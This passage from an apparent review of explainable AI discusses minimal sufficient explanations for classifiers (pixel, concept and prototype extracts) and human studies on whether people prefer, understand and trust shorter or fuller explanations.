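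Expert readers can find a network's extracts unconvincing too. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a language model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then used two programs to extract the passages behind its predictions. For ten cases, one legal expert marked the facts that supported a violation. Another expert judged whether each set of passages, from the programs or from the first expert, supported the outcome and was enough to decide it.

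The programs' extracts did well on automatic tests of sufficiency, which measure how much of the model's confidence remains when it receives only the extract. Even so, the model's apparent reasons differed substantially from the experts'. With ten cases and a single judge, the study is too small to establish how common such disagreement is, but it shows that good sufficiency scores do not guarantee reasons a lawyer would accept.

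### Pixels that hardly anyone else can read

With images, the gap between networks and people is even wider. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for minimal sets of pixels that keep a network's confidence above a threshold when an average value replaces all the other pixels. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and ships, less than 5% of an image was enough, on average, for 99% confidence.

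The test with people used 100 photographs that the networks had classified correctly and confidently. Four participants saw the most important 5% of each image's pixels, then 30%, then 50%. With 5% of the pixels, they named the right class 19.2% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, and people recognise about 94% of the complete photographs.

Carter and colleagues also gave the 5% extracts made with one network to other networks trained on complete images:

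| Who classified the extracts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| the network used to make them | 94.8% |
| another network of the same design | 25.8% |
| networks of two other designs | 29.2% and 27.5% |
| people, with extracts from three networks | 19.2% |

Other networks did only slightly better than people. Most of these extracts work only for the network they came from, so the difference between how people and machines process images is only part of the problem.

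However, when Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only 5% extracts, the networks classified new extracts almost as accurately as ordinary networks classify full images. The team concludes that the extracts contain real statistical patterns in the photographs. Another possibility is that the positions of the kept pixels alone reveal the original network's prediction, because that network processed the whole image to determine which pixels to keep.

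More accurate networks do not necessarily have larger or more readable sets. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared 15 networks using approximately minimal sets of pixels. One large recent network needed 5% of the image on average and classified 89% of the test images correctly, while an older one needed 25% and classified 81% correctly. Kelly and colleagues mostly avoid calling these sets explanations, because many are so small that it is not obvious how well they would explain anything to a person.

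Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, but Kelly and colleagues found the opposite for all 15 networks. This may be partly because Carter and colleagues required a minimum confidence, whereas Kelly and colleagues required only that the most likely class stay the same. Until someone explains the difference, the size of a set is an unreliable sign that an image has been misclassified.

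### Regions of a photograph

People do better with connected regions than with scattered pixels. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides photographs into 49 patches and reports that, for 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer are enough for a confident and correct classification. Ten patches cover only about a fifth of the picture, but each patch can contain a recognisable part of an object.

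Schuessler and Weiß (2019), in *Minimalistic Explanations*, tested regions of this kind in a small pilot study. They photographed seven everyday objects and used LIME to find the regions that supported a network's label. Four volunteers marked the regions they considered important for their own labels. The researchers called both kinds of region "anchors" but did not use the Anchors program. They cut the regions out of paper by hand and smoothed the edges.

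Twenty researchers from various fields took part, and 15 handed in their questionnaires. Each saw one extract per object, made either by a person or by LIME, and tried to name the object. They succeeded 75.64% of the time when the extract explained a correct label and 18.52% of the time when it explained a wrong one. These percentages combine the human and LIME extracts, so the higher one does not measure how well people interpret a network's reasons.

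Schuessler and Weiß also asked people to assume that an algorithm had made the extract and to rate how far they would trust the classifier on a five-point scale. Trust averaged 3.83 for extracts made by people, 28% higher than the 2.99 for those made by LIME. The abstract gives the difference as 79%, which matches the difference between the scores for correct and wrong labels (3.89 and 2.17).

The volunteers who marked the regions often said they had chosen a label because of how several parts were arranged. One circled almost an entire bottle opener to explain why it looked like a key. Even a large set of regions cannot express such a relationship.

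### What an auditor could learn

An unreadable extract is a failure if its purpose is to tell a customer why a classifier reached its decision. Someone checking the classifier for faults may still find it useful. Carter and colleagues mention a cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared in photographs because dermatologists already suspected cancer. An extract showing the ruler would be a poor reason for a diagnosis, but it would be very useful for revealing this fault.

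Carter and colleagues' own extracts included similar cases. The sufficient pixels for a photograph of a pizza were mostly on the plate and the table, and those for a traffic light were in the sky. They argue that a faithful method should report such patterns even if they look like nonsense. A method designed to produce sensible-looking reasons could hide the fault and lead users to believe that the network works as intended.

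This argument depends on whether the network uses the same cues when it has the whole input. A photograph that is 95% grey, or a question reduced to the word "did", is unlike anything in ordinary training data. The network's answer to it may reflect a weakness in handling strange inputs and be weak evidence of how it answered the original. Feng and colleagues compare their shortened texts to adversarial examples, inputs altered to expose a network's errors, rather than treating them as explanations of the original prediction.

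Explanations with a full formal guarantee would remove part of this doubt, because the guarantee does not depend on the filler. But they can include most of the pixels in a picture of a digit, so people might recognise the digit only because they can see most of it.

An auditor would also have the original image for comparison. Pixels from the sky are hard to identify alone, but their position is obvious next to the full photograph of a traffic light. Tests that show people only the extract are therefore weak evidence of its value for auditing. None of these studies asked people to use extracts to find a hidden fault in a network.

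### Prototypes instead of pixels

Some researchers want to keep the formal approach but change the units of explanation. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, argue that pixels are the wrong level of abstraction for people. They work with networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are parts of training images stored as typical of a class. Each match adds to the class scores.

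In their invented example, a network classifies a photograph as showing either an emperor penguin or a royal penguin. The prototypes have names only to help the reader.

| Prototype | Strength of match | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| black back | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

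Multiplying each match by its weight and adding the results gives 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. The usual explanation for such a network shows only the strongest matches, here the royal beak. But another photograph could match the royal beak just as well and also match the emperor beak at 6 and the neck patch at 7. Emperor would then score 137 against 115 for royal, so the match to the royal beak does not guarantee a classification of royal.

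One of the team's methods lists prototypes from strongest match to weakest until the class is certain. It allows each unlisted match to be anything from zero to the weakest listed match. With only the royal beak listed, the other matches could be as high as 8, and emperor could beat royal by 216 to 120. Adding the neck patch limits the other matches to 3. Royal then wins by 95 to 81 even in the worst case, so these two prototypes are sufficient.

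The explanation for "royal penguin" therefore includes a feature typical of emperor penguins. It belongs there because it matched only weakly, but a reader can't tell that from the name "neck patch". The high price in the explanation for the expensive car posed the same problem.

With real images, the explanations were far longer. This method needed an average of 9 prototypes for handwritten digits, 25 for cars, 41 for CIFAR-10 and 239 for birds. Two other methods list pairs of a prototype and a position in the image. The better one needed about nine pairs for CIFAR-10 but more than 10,000 for birds. Explanations were usually longer for wrong predictions, and those for wrong bird predictions included all 98,000 possible pairs. The methods rely on estimated limits for the matches, so some of these explanations may be longer than necessary.

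Soria and colleagues did not test their explanations on people, and they call explanations of this size "arguably not human-interpretable". They regard this as a finding about the networks. On every dataset except the digits, the ten strongest matches were usually too few to guarantee a prototype network's decision, so showing a user only those ten makes the network look easier to understand than it is.

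### Concepts instead of pixels

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* uses words as units and gets much shorter explanations. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a vocabulary of 150 to 300 concepts, such as "harbour" or "wheel". CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, helps to locate each concept as a direction in the network's internal representation of an image.
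2. Keep some concepts and erase the others, by changing the representation so that their strength becomes zero.
3. Run the last part of the network. If the class stays the same, the program accepts the remaining concepts as sufficient and removes any that it can do without.

The concept "harbour" is enough to explain how the network classified some pictures of ships, and "taxi" is enough for many pictures of cars. Most explanations have eight concepts or fewer, and those with one or two tend to apply to the most images. This is partly because one of the three search programs looked only for explanations with up to two concepts. For most groups of images that the network classified the same way, ten or fewer explanations covered the whole group.

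The guarantee is weaker than the name "abductive" suggests. By definition, the class should stay the same whichever of the other concepts are present, but the program checks only the case in which it has erased them all. This is another form of masking, applied to concepts instead of pixels. The program assumes that restoring a concept never changes the class. In tests on eight groups of images, this assumption held in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the group.

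The researchers had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judge which concepts were relevant to each class, rather than asking people whether the explanations made sense. Most of the networks' explanations contained more relevant concepts than irrelevant ones, but many included both. One explanation for "ship" consisted of boat, sausage, wreck and sea.

Familiar words can also be hard to interpret. The most common explanations for cars included "flight" with a minus sign, meaning the representation points away from that concept. A different way of erasing concepts produced "wheel" and a negative "barrier" for the same group of cars. A reader who sees only one of these lists could mistake a result of the erasing method for a fact about the network.

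Pixels come directly from the image, but concept names depend on a translation between the network and CLIP. The researchers suspect that one type of network may have produced more implausible explanations than the others because of a poor translation rather than the network's own reasoning. An auditor who finds "sausage" among the reasons for "ship" would have to check the translation before blaming the network.

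## Do people prefer and trust shorter explanations?

People often prefer the explanation with the fewest causes when they have to guess what happened, but they often favour a fuller account when they rate how well a text explains something. Psychologists have studied both tendencies, mostly with explanations of illnesses and everyday events.

### Fewer causes or a fuller account

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to explain an alien's two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one symptom each. Without knowing how common the diseases were, 96% of the students chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

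In a second experiment, 144 other students also learned how common each disease was. In the most extreme version, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases occur independently, about 67% of aliens have both of the common ones (610/750 × 620/750), and about 7% have the rare one. The two-disease explanation was about ten times as likely, yet over a third of the students who saw these figures still chose the single disease. Across all versions, students chose as if, before considering how common the diseases were, they thought a one-disease explanation was about four times as likely as a two-disease one.

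The preference for simple explanations disappeared when the evidence clearly favoured two causes. But Lombrozo also found that people who chose a simple, unlikely explanation later overestimated how common its cause was.

These students were choosing between competing guesses about an unknown cause, so simplicity could help them judge which guess was true. But abductive explanations of the same decision are all correct, as with the four for the cheap car, so the shortest is no more likely to be true than the others.

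The preference also depends on how the causes and effects are connected. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports on 544 adults who each compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They preferred one cause over two most strongly when explaining two separate effects, as with the alien. The preference was modest when the two causes jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed in another arrangement. An abductive explanation most resembles the joint-cause case, because its features together guarantee one output.

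According to *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely before considering the evidence, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. They preferred simple explanations more strongly when causes always produced their effects than when chance played a part. A full formal guarantee has no exceptions, so readers who knew about it might be more willing to accept a short list.

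Statistical information can change people's preferences too. Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes experiments with 2,820 participants, who preferred simple causes when they had no figures on how reliable or common the causes were. When they had these figures, the preference often weakened and reversed. Lim (2018) argues from five studies that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains.

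Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Explainable agency* earlier research in which people rated explanations from websites such as Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five". They gave better ratings to longer explanations and to those with more causal mechanisms. Zemla et al. (2023) conclude from five experiments that people care less about whether an explanation has few causes when it describes how the causes work. Explanations with more causes can include more of this detail, which gives people a greater sense of understanding.

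An abductive explanation, which only lists feature values, has no such detail.

An explanation with fewer causes also isn't necessarily shorter in words. The alien's one-disease and two-disease explanations differ by only a few words, while a detailed account of a single cause can fill a page. Formal methods count features, and the number of features may not match the number of causes or words, since a sentence can become much longer without mentioning another feature.

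### Three explanations of the same car

Maruf and colleagues, who trained the car classifier, also asked 40 people to rate explanations of its decisions. The participants imagined that they ran a car dealership and were trying out an AI system. For each of four cars, they guessed what the system would predict, then saw its prediction and three explanations side by side. The explanations for the expensive car were:

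- **Short:** the car is acceptable mainly because it has four seats and a medium safety rating.
- **With a contrast:** the short explanation, plus the fact that the car is acceptable despite its high price and would be unacceptable with two seats.
- **With a share:** the short explanation, plus the fact that the system accepts 85 out of 100 cars with the same seats and safety rating.

The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

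| Statement | Short | With a contrast | With a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I like this explanation | 3.40 | 5.21 | 5.18 |
| It helps me understand the AI's reasoning | 4.43 | 5.64 | 5.58 |
| It is complete | 3.71 | 5.02 | 4.78 |
| It makes me want to act on the prediction | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.59 |
| It contains misleading, contradictory or irrelevant information | 2.12 | 2.30 | 2.14 |

Both longer versions did significantly better than the short one on the first four statements. There was no significant difference on the last, so people did not seem to see the additions as clutter.

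For the expensive car, the short explanation has 21 words, the one with a contrast has 48 and the one with a share has 46. The short explanation and the one with a share name the same two features, so the number of features cannot explain why people liked one more than the other.

The study cannot separate the effect of length from that of content, because the longer versions always contained more information. Maruf and colleagues left length out of their analysis for this reason. Showing the explanations together may also have widened the gap, because each longer version included everything in the short one and participants could see what the short one lacked. A customer who receives a single explanation has nothing to compare it with.

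The short explanation is also not abductive, so some people may have disliked it because it was too weak a reason rather than because it was short.

Participants correctly guessed the system's prediction 84% of the time. When they guessed wrong, they still liked the longer explanations better, but the other differences were no longer significant. This is weak evidence that the advantage disappears, because there were few wrong guesses. The paper's text gives 35, although 16% of 160 responses is about 26.

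Maruf and colleagues also asked participants which missing features they had expected to see. When an explanation left out the price, at least 75% of participants said they had expected it. Among explanations with a contrast, those that omitted an expected feature scored lower than the others for completeness (4.84 against 5.76) and liking (5.05 against 5.86). The difference for understanding was smaller and not significant (5.58 against 5.90).

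This matters when choosing between equally correct explanations. Of the cheap car's four abductive explanations, only the shortest, with three features, includes the price. Readers would probably also find it the most complete, but this is a coincidence. Instead of relying on length, a program could ask readers which features they expect and try to remove those last.

All these results are ratings. Nobody had to predict the classifier's output after reading an explanation, so the scores for understanding measure only how much people felt an explanation helped. Maruf and colleagues also note that when people used explanations to make decisions in an earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues, they preferred simple ones.

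### Which details people miss

Blom and colleagues worked with a program that reasons by logic, so their explanations started out as proofs. The program, called Consensus, might conclude from a ship's movements and a set of rules that the ship is fishing illegally. Its full proofs are hard for most people to read, so the researchers used three ways of shortening them:

- removing repeated facts and trivial logical steps
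- removing the general rules that connect the facts to the conclusion
- removing background knowledge

They combined these to produce explanations at several levels of detail for 18 scenarios about the weather or activity at sea. They recruited 123 members of the public and analysed the answers of 111. Each person saw six pairs of explanations, one more detailed than the other, and rated both for understanding, detail, satisfaction, completeness and trustworthiness.

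People generally rated the more detailed explanation higher, but not when the extra detail was repetition. The full proof scored no better than the version without repeated facts and trivial steps, and 65% of participants said the full proof added no helpful information. Including background knowledge had mixed effects. One explanation of a heatwave warning included the fact that 35 degrees is more than 24 and 25, which participants dismissed as common sense. In another scenario, a participant found the humidity level useful for understanding why a thunderstorm might trigger asthma.

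The general rules, which appeared as footnotes, were more popular. Many participants said the rules helped them see how the facts fitted together. Five people with a defence background gave similar ratings. One of them valued the definition of "illegal fishing activities" because an activity can fall under that term without involving any fish.

Dropping a redundant feature, as an abductive explanation does, resembles removing a repeated fact, which did not lower ratings. But an abductive explanation also leaves out any general rule about how the classifier works, and readers missed this kind of information when it was left out. A sentence such as "any car with these values is acceptable, whatever its other features" might supply some of that information without adding a feature.

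Blom and colleagues used a looser significance threshold than usual (0.1 instead of 0.05), and five experts are too few to represent a profession. They also acknowledge that they measured what people liked, not whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision.

### Shorter answers to narrower questions

An explanation can also be shorter because it answers a narrower question. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* gives the example of a software agent that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts, including that the agent wanted kitchen coffee and that a colleague was not in her office. The answer to "Why did you fetch your own card instead of borrowing one?" has only two: the agent's own card was available, and it prefers using its own to borrowing.

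In simulations, the median length of these contrastive answers stayed about the same once full answers had more than ten parts. The study then tested both kinds on people, using three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full answers, another saw contrastive answers and a third saw none. The analysis covered 104 people.

At the end, all participants compared the two kinds of answer for all six scenarios. They preferred the contrastive answer in two scenarios, preferred the full answer in two, and had no significant preference in the other two. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the quality of the answers or in whether they thought the level of detail was right.

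One contrastive answer may have failed because it addressed the wrong alternative. It explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Someone who wondered why the robot was flipping the pancake at all would have learned more from the full answer.

The median ratings of trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| System | Contrastive answers | No answers | Full answers |
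|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 |

Elsewhere, the paper swaps the two medians for full answers, but the order of the three groups is the same. Contrastive answers led to significantly more trust than full ones for both systems. Neither kind differed significantly from giving no answer, so contrastive answers may only have avoided a loss of trust that full ones caused.

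In the two scenarios where people preferred the full answer, those who had received it were significantly less sure that the system had acted correctly than those who had received no answer. Giving people the explanation they prefer could therefore make them trust a system less, even when it works well.

### Trusting an explanation

People can trust an explanation without trusting the system it describes. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied how much 17 people trusted explanations of a program that recommended music to them. They varied the explanations' soundness (how truthfully they described the program) and completeness (how much of the program they described).

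The program chose songs using 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations described those trees, while the least sound described a single tree that used one feature and was trained to imitate them. The more complete explanations also showed how certain the program was and included more of the listeners whose tastes it had used. The most complete ones added an overview of the whole process.

Participants who received explanations that were both highly sound and highly complete had three of the four best scores for understanding the program, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected such explanations to overwhelm people. Most of those who received medium levels of both had some of the lowest scores. The researchers conclude that completeness matters more than soundness for understanding, and that more complete explanations also made people feel they were worth the effort of reading. People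 lost trust in the explanations when soundness was very low.

An abductive explanation is sound but far from complete, since it gives only one of possibly many reasons for a single decision. If the results of the music study also applied to abductive explanations, readers would have no particular reason to distrust them but might learn little from them about the classifier. However, the study split only 17 people between four kinds of explanation, about four per group, and the researchers analysed the results mainly by interpreting what participants said.

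People lost trust because the explanation replaced the program's reasoning with something simpler, not because it left parts out. Two features picked by an approximate method could have the same problem as the one-feature tree, but two features that a solver has proved sufficient would not, even though the lists might look identical to a reader.

### Following the system more often

Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, examine software that suggests diagnoses and treatments. They cite research suggesting that users often rely on such software too much, even when its suggestions are wrong, and propose that explanations might reduce this. But *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023), which compares four kinds of explanation for clinical software, warns that explanations in general can lead people to rely too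 much on an AI's recommendations.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, measured reliance by having people choose between the AI's judgement and their own. A model estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten features, and 236 participants saw one of four things alongside its estimates:

- no explanation
- a score for the importance of each feature
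- a point counterfactual, which gives one set of changes that would lower the estimate by €50,000
- an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for those changes

The experiment had three parts. People first estimated the true price of 20 houses after seeing the model's estimate and any explanation. They then estimated both the true price and the model's estimate for 20 more houses, without seeing either beforehand. Finally, they decided for each of 30 houses whether to let the model estimate the price or do it themselves. More accurate results gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card.

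| Measure | Interval counterfactual against no explanation | Other explanations against no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the true price with the AI's help | more accurate | no significant difference |
| Predicting the AI's output | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Choosing the AI, all features shown | more often | no significant difference |
| Choosing the AI, three features hidden | no significant difference | no significant difference |

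Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, though they describe interval counterfactuals as clearly superior. Only the interval version beat having no explanation, which is weaker evidence than beating the other two types directly. The researchers also count accuracy about the true price as a sign that people understand the model. Predicting the model's output tests understanding more directly, and none of the explanations significantly improved those predictions.

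The interval version gives readers more to take in than the point version because it has two limits instead of one value. It also covers more possible changes, just as "four or more seats" covers more cars than "four seats".

These results do not show whether people relied on the AI at the right times. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the AI, so following it more often was probably a good strategy overall. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether the extra trust was justified would require varying the model's accuracy.

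An explanation can help people make more correct decisions overall while making them worse at catching a classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier with two classes is right in 90 of 100 cases. A person follows 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and chooses the other class the rest of the time. The person is then right in 77 cases, 72 by following the classifier and five by overruling it. Now suppose an explanation makes the person ten percentage points more likely to follow any answer, right or wrong. The person is then right in 85 cases, but catches only four of the classifier's ten mistakes instead of five.

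If the classifier were right in only 50 cases, the total would be 65 with or without the same explanation. In both situations, the explanation makes the person follow the classifier more often, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Earlier experiments give some reason for concern, because the rules about insulin doses and the visible coefficients for apartment prices did not reliably help people notice a system's mistakes, even though they were short and accurate.

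### Telling people about the proof

Readers can't tell from a list of features whether a solver has proved that the list is sufficient. Someone would have to tell them, and being told might affect their trust more than the length of the list.

None of the experiments described here tested this by giving everyone the same explanation and telling only some of them that it was proved. Blom and colleagues tested explanations that came from logical proofs, but participants learned only that the conclusion was the system's "prediction". The car study came close in a different way, because one version of its explanations gave the share of matching training cars that had received the same prediction. If all of them had, the share would have been shown as "all 100" instead of a figure such as 85. An abductive explanation would always produce "all 100", because its guarantee covers every matching car.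 But the published ratings do not show whether people responded differently to "all 100" than to lower figures.

A proof could justify more trust in the explanation, but it doesn't show whether the classifier's decision is right. The car classifier was 95.67% accurate on the roughly 207 cars that Maruf and colleagues set aside for testing, so it misjudged about nine. Each of those wrong decisions has an abductive explanation, which a solver could prove as rigorously as the explanation of a correct decision. The proof would establish that the classifier gives the same class to every car that matches the explanation, including any others it misjudges.

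Proofs from a program like Consensus tell people more about the world than proofs about a classifier's predictions do. If the facts about a ship and the rules about fishing are true, a valid proof shows that the conclusion is also true. A classifier's prediction can be wrong even when the instance's features are correct and the proof is valid, because the classifier has learned an imperfect rule from its training data.

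The wording of an announcement could therefore affect whether a customer questions a refusal. A customer who reads "this refusal has a mathematically proven explanation" might conclude that the refusal itself is beyond dispute. "Our system refuses everyone with these two characteristics" expresses the same guarantee but leaves the customer free to ask whether the system should refuse those people.
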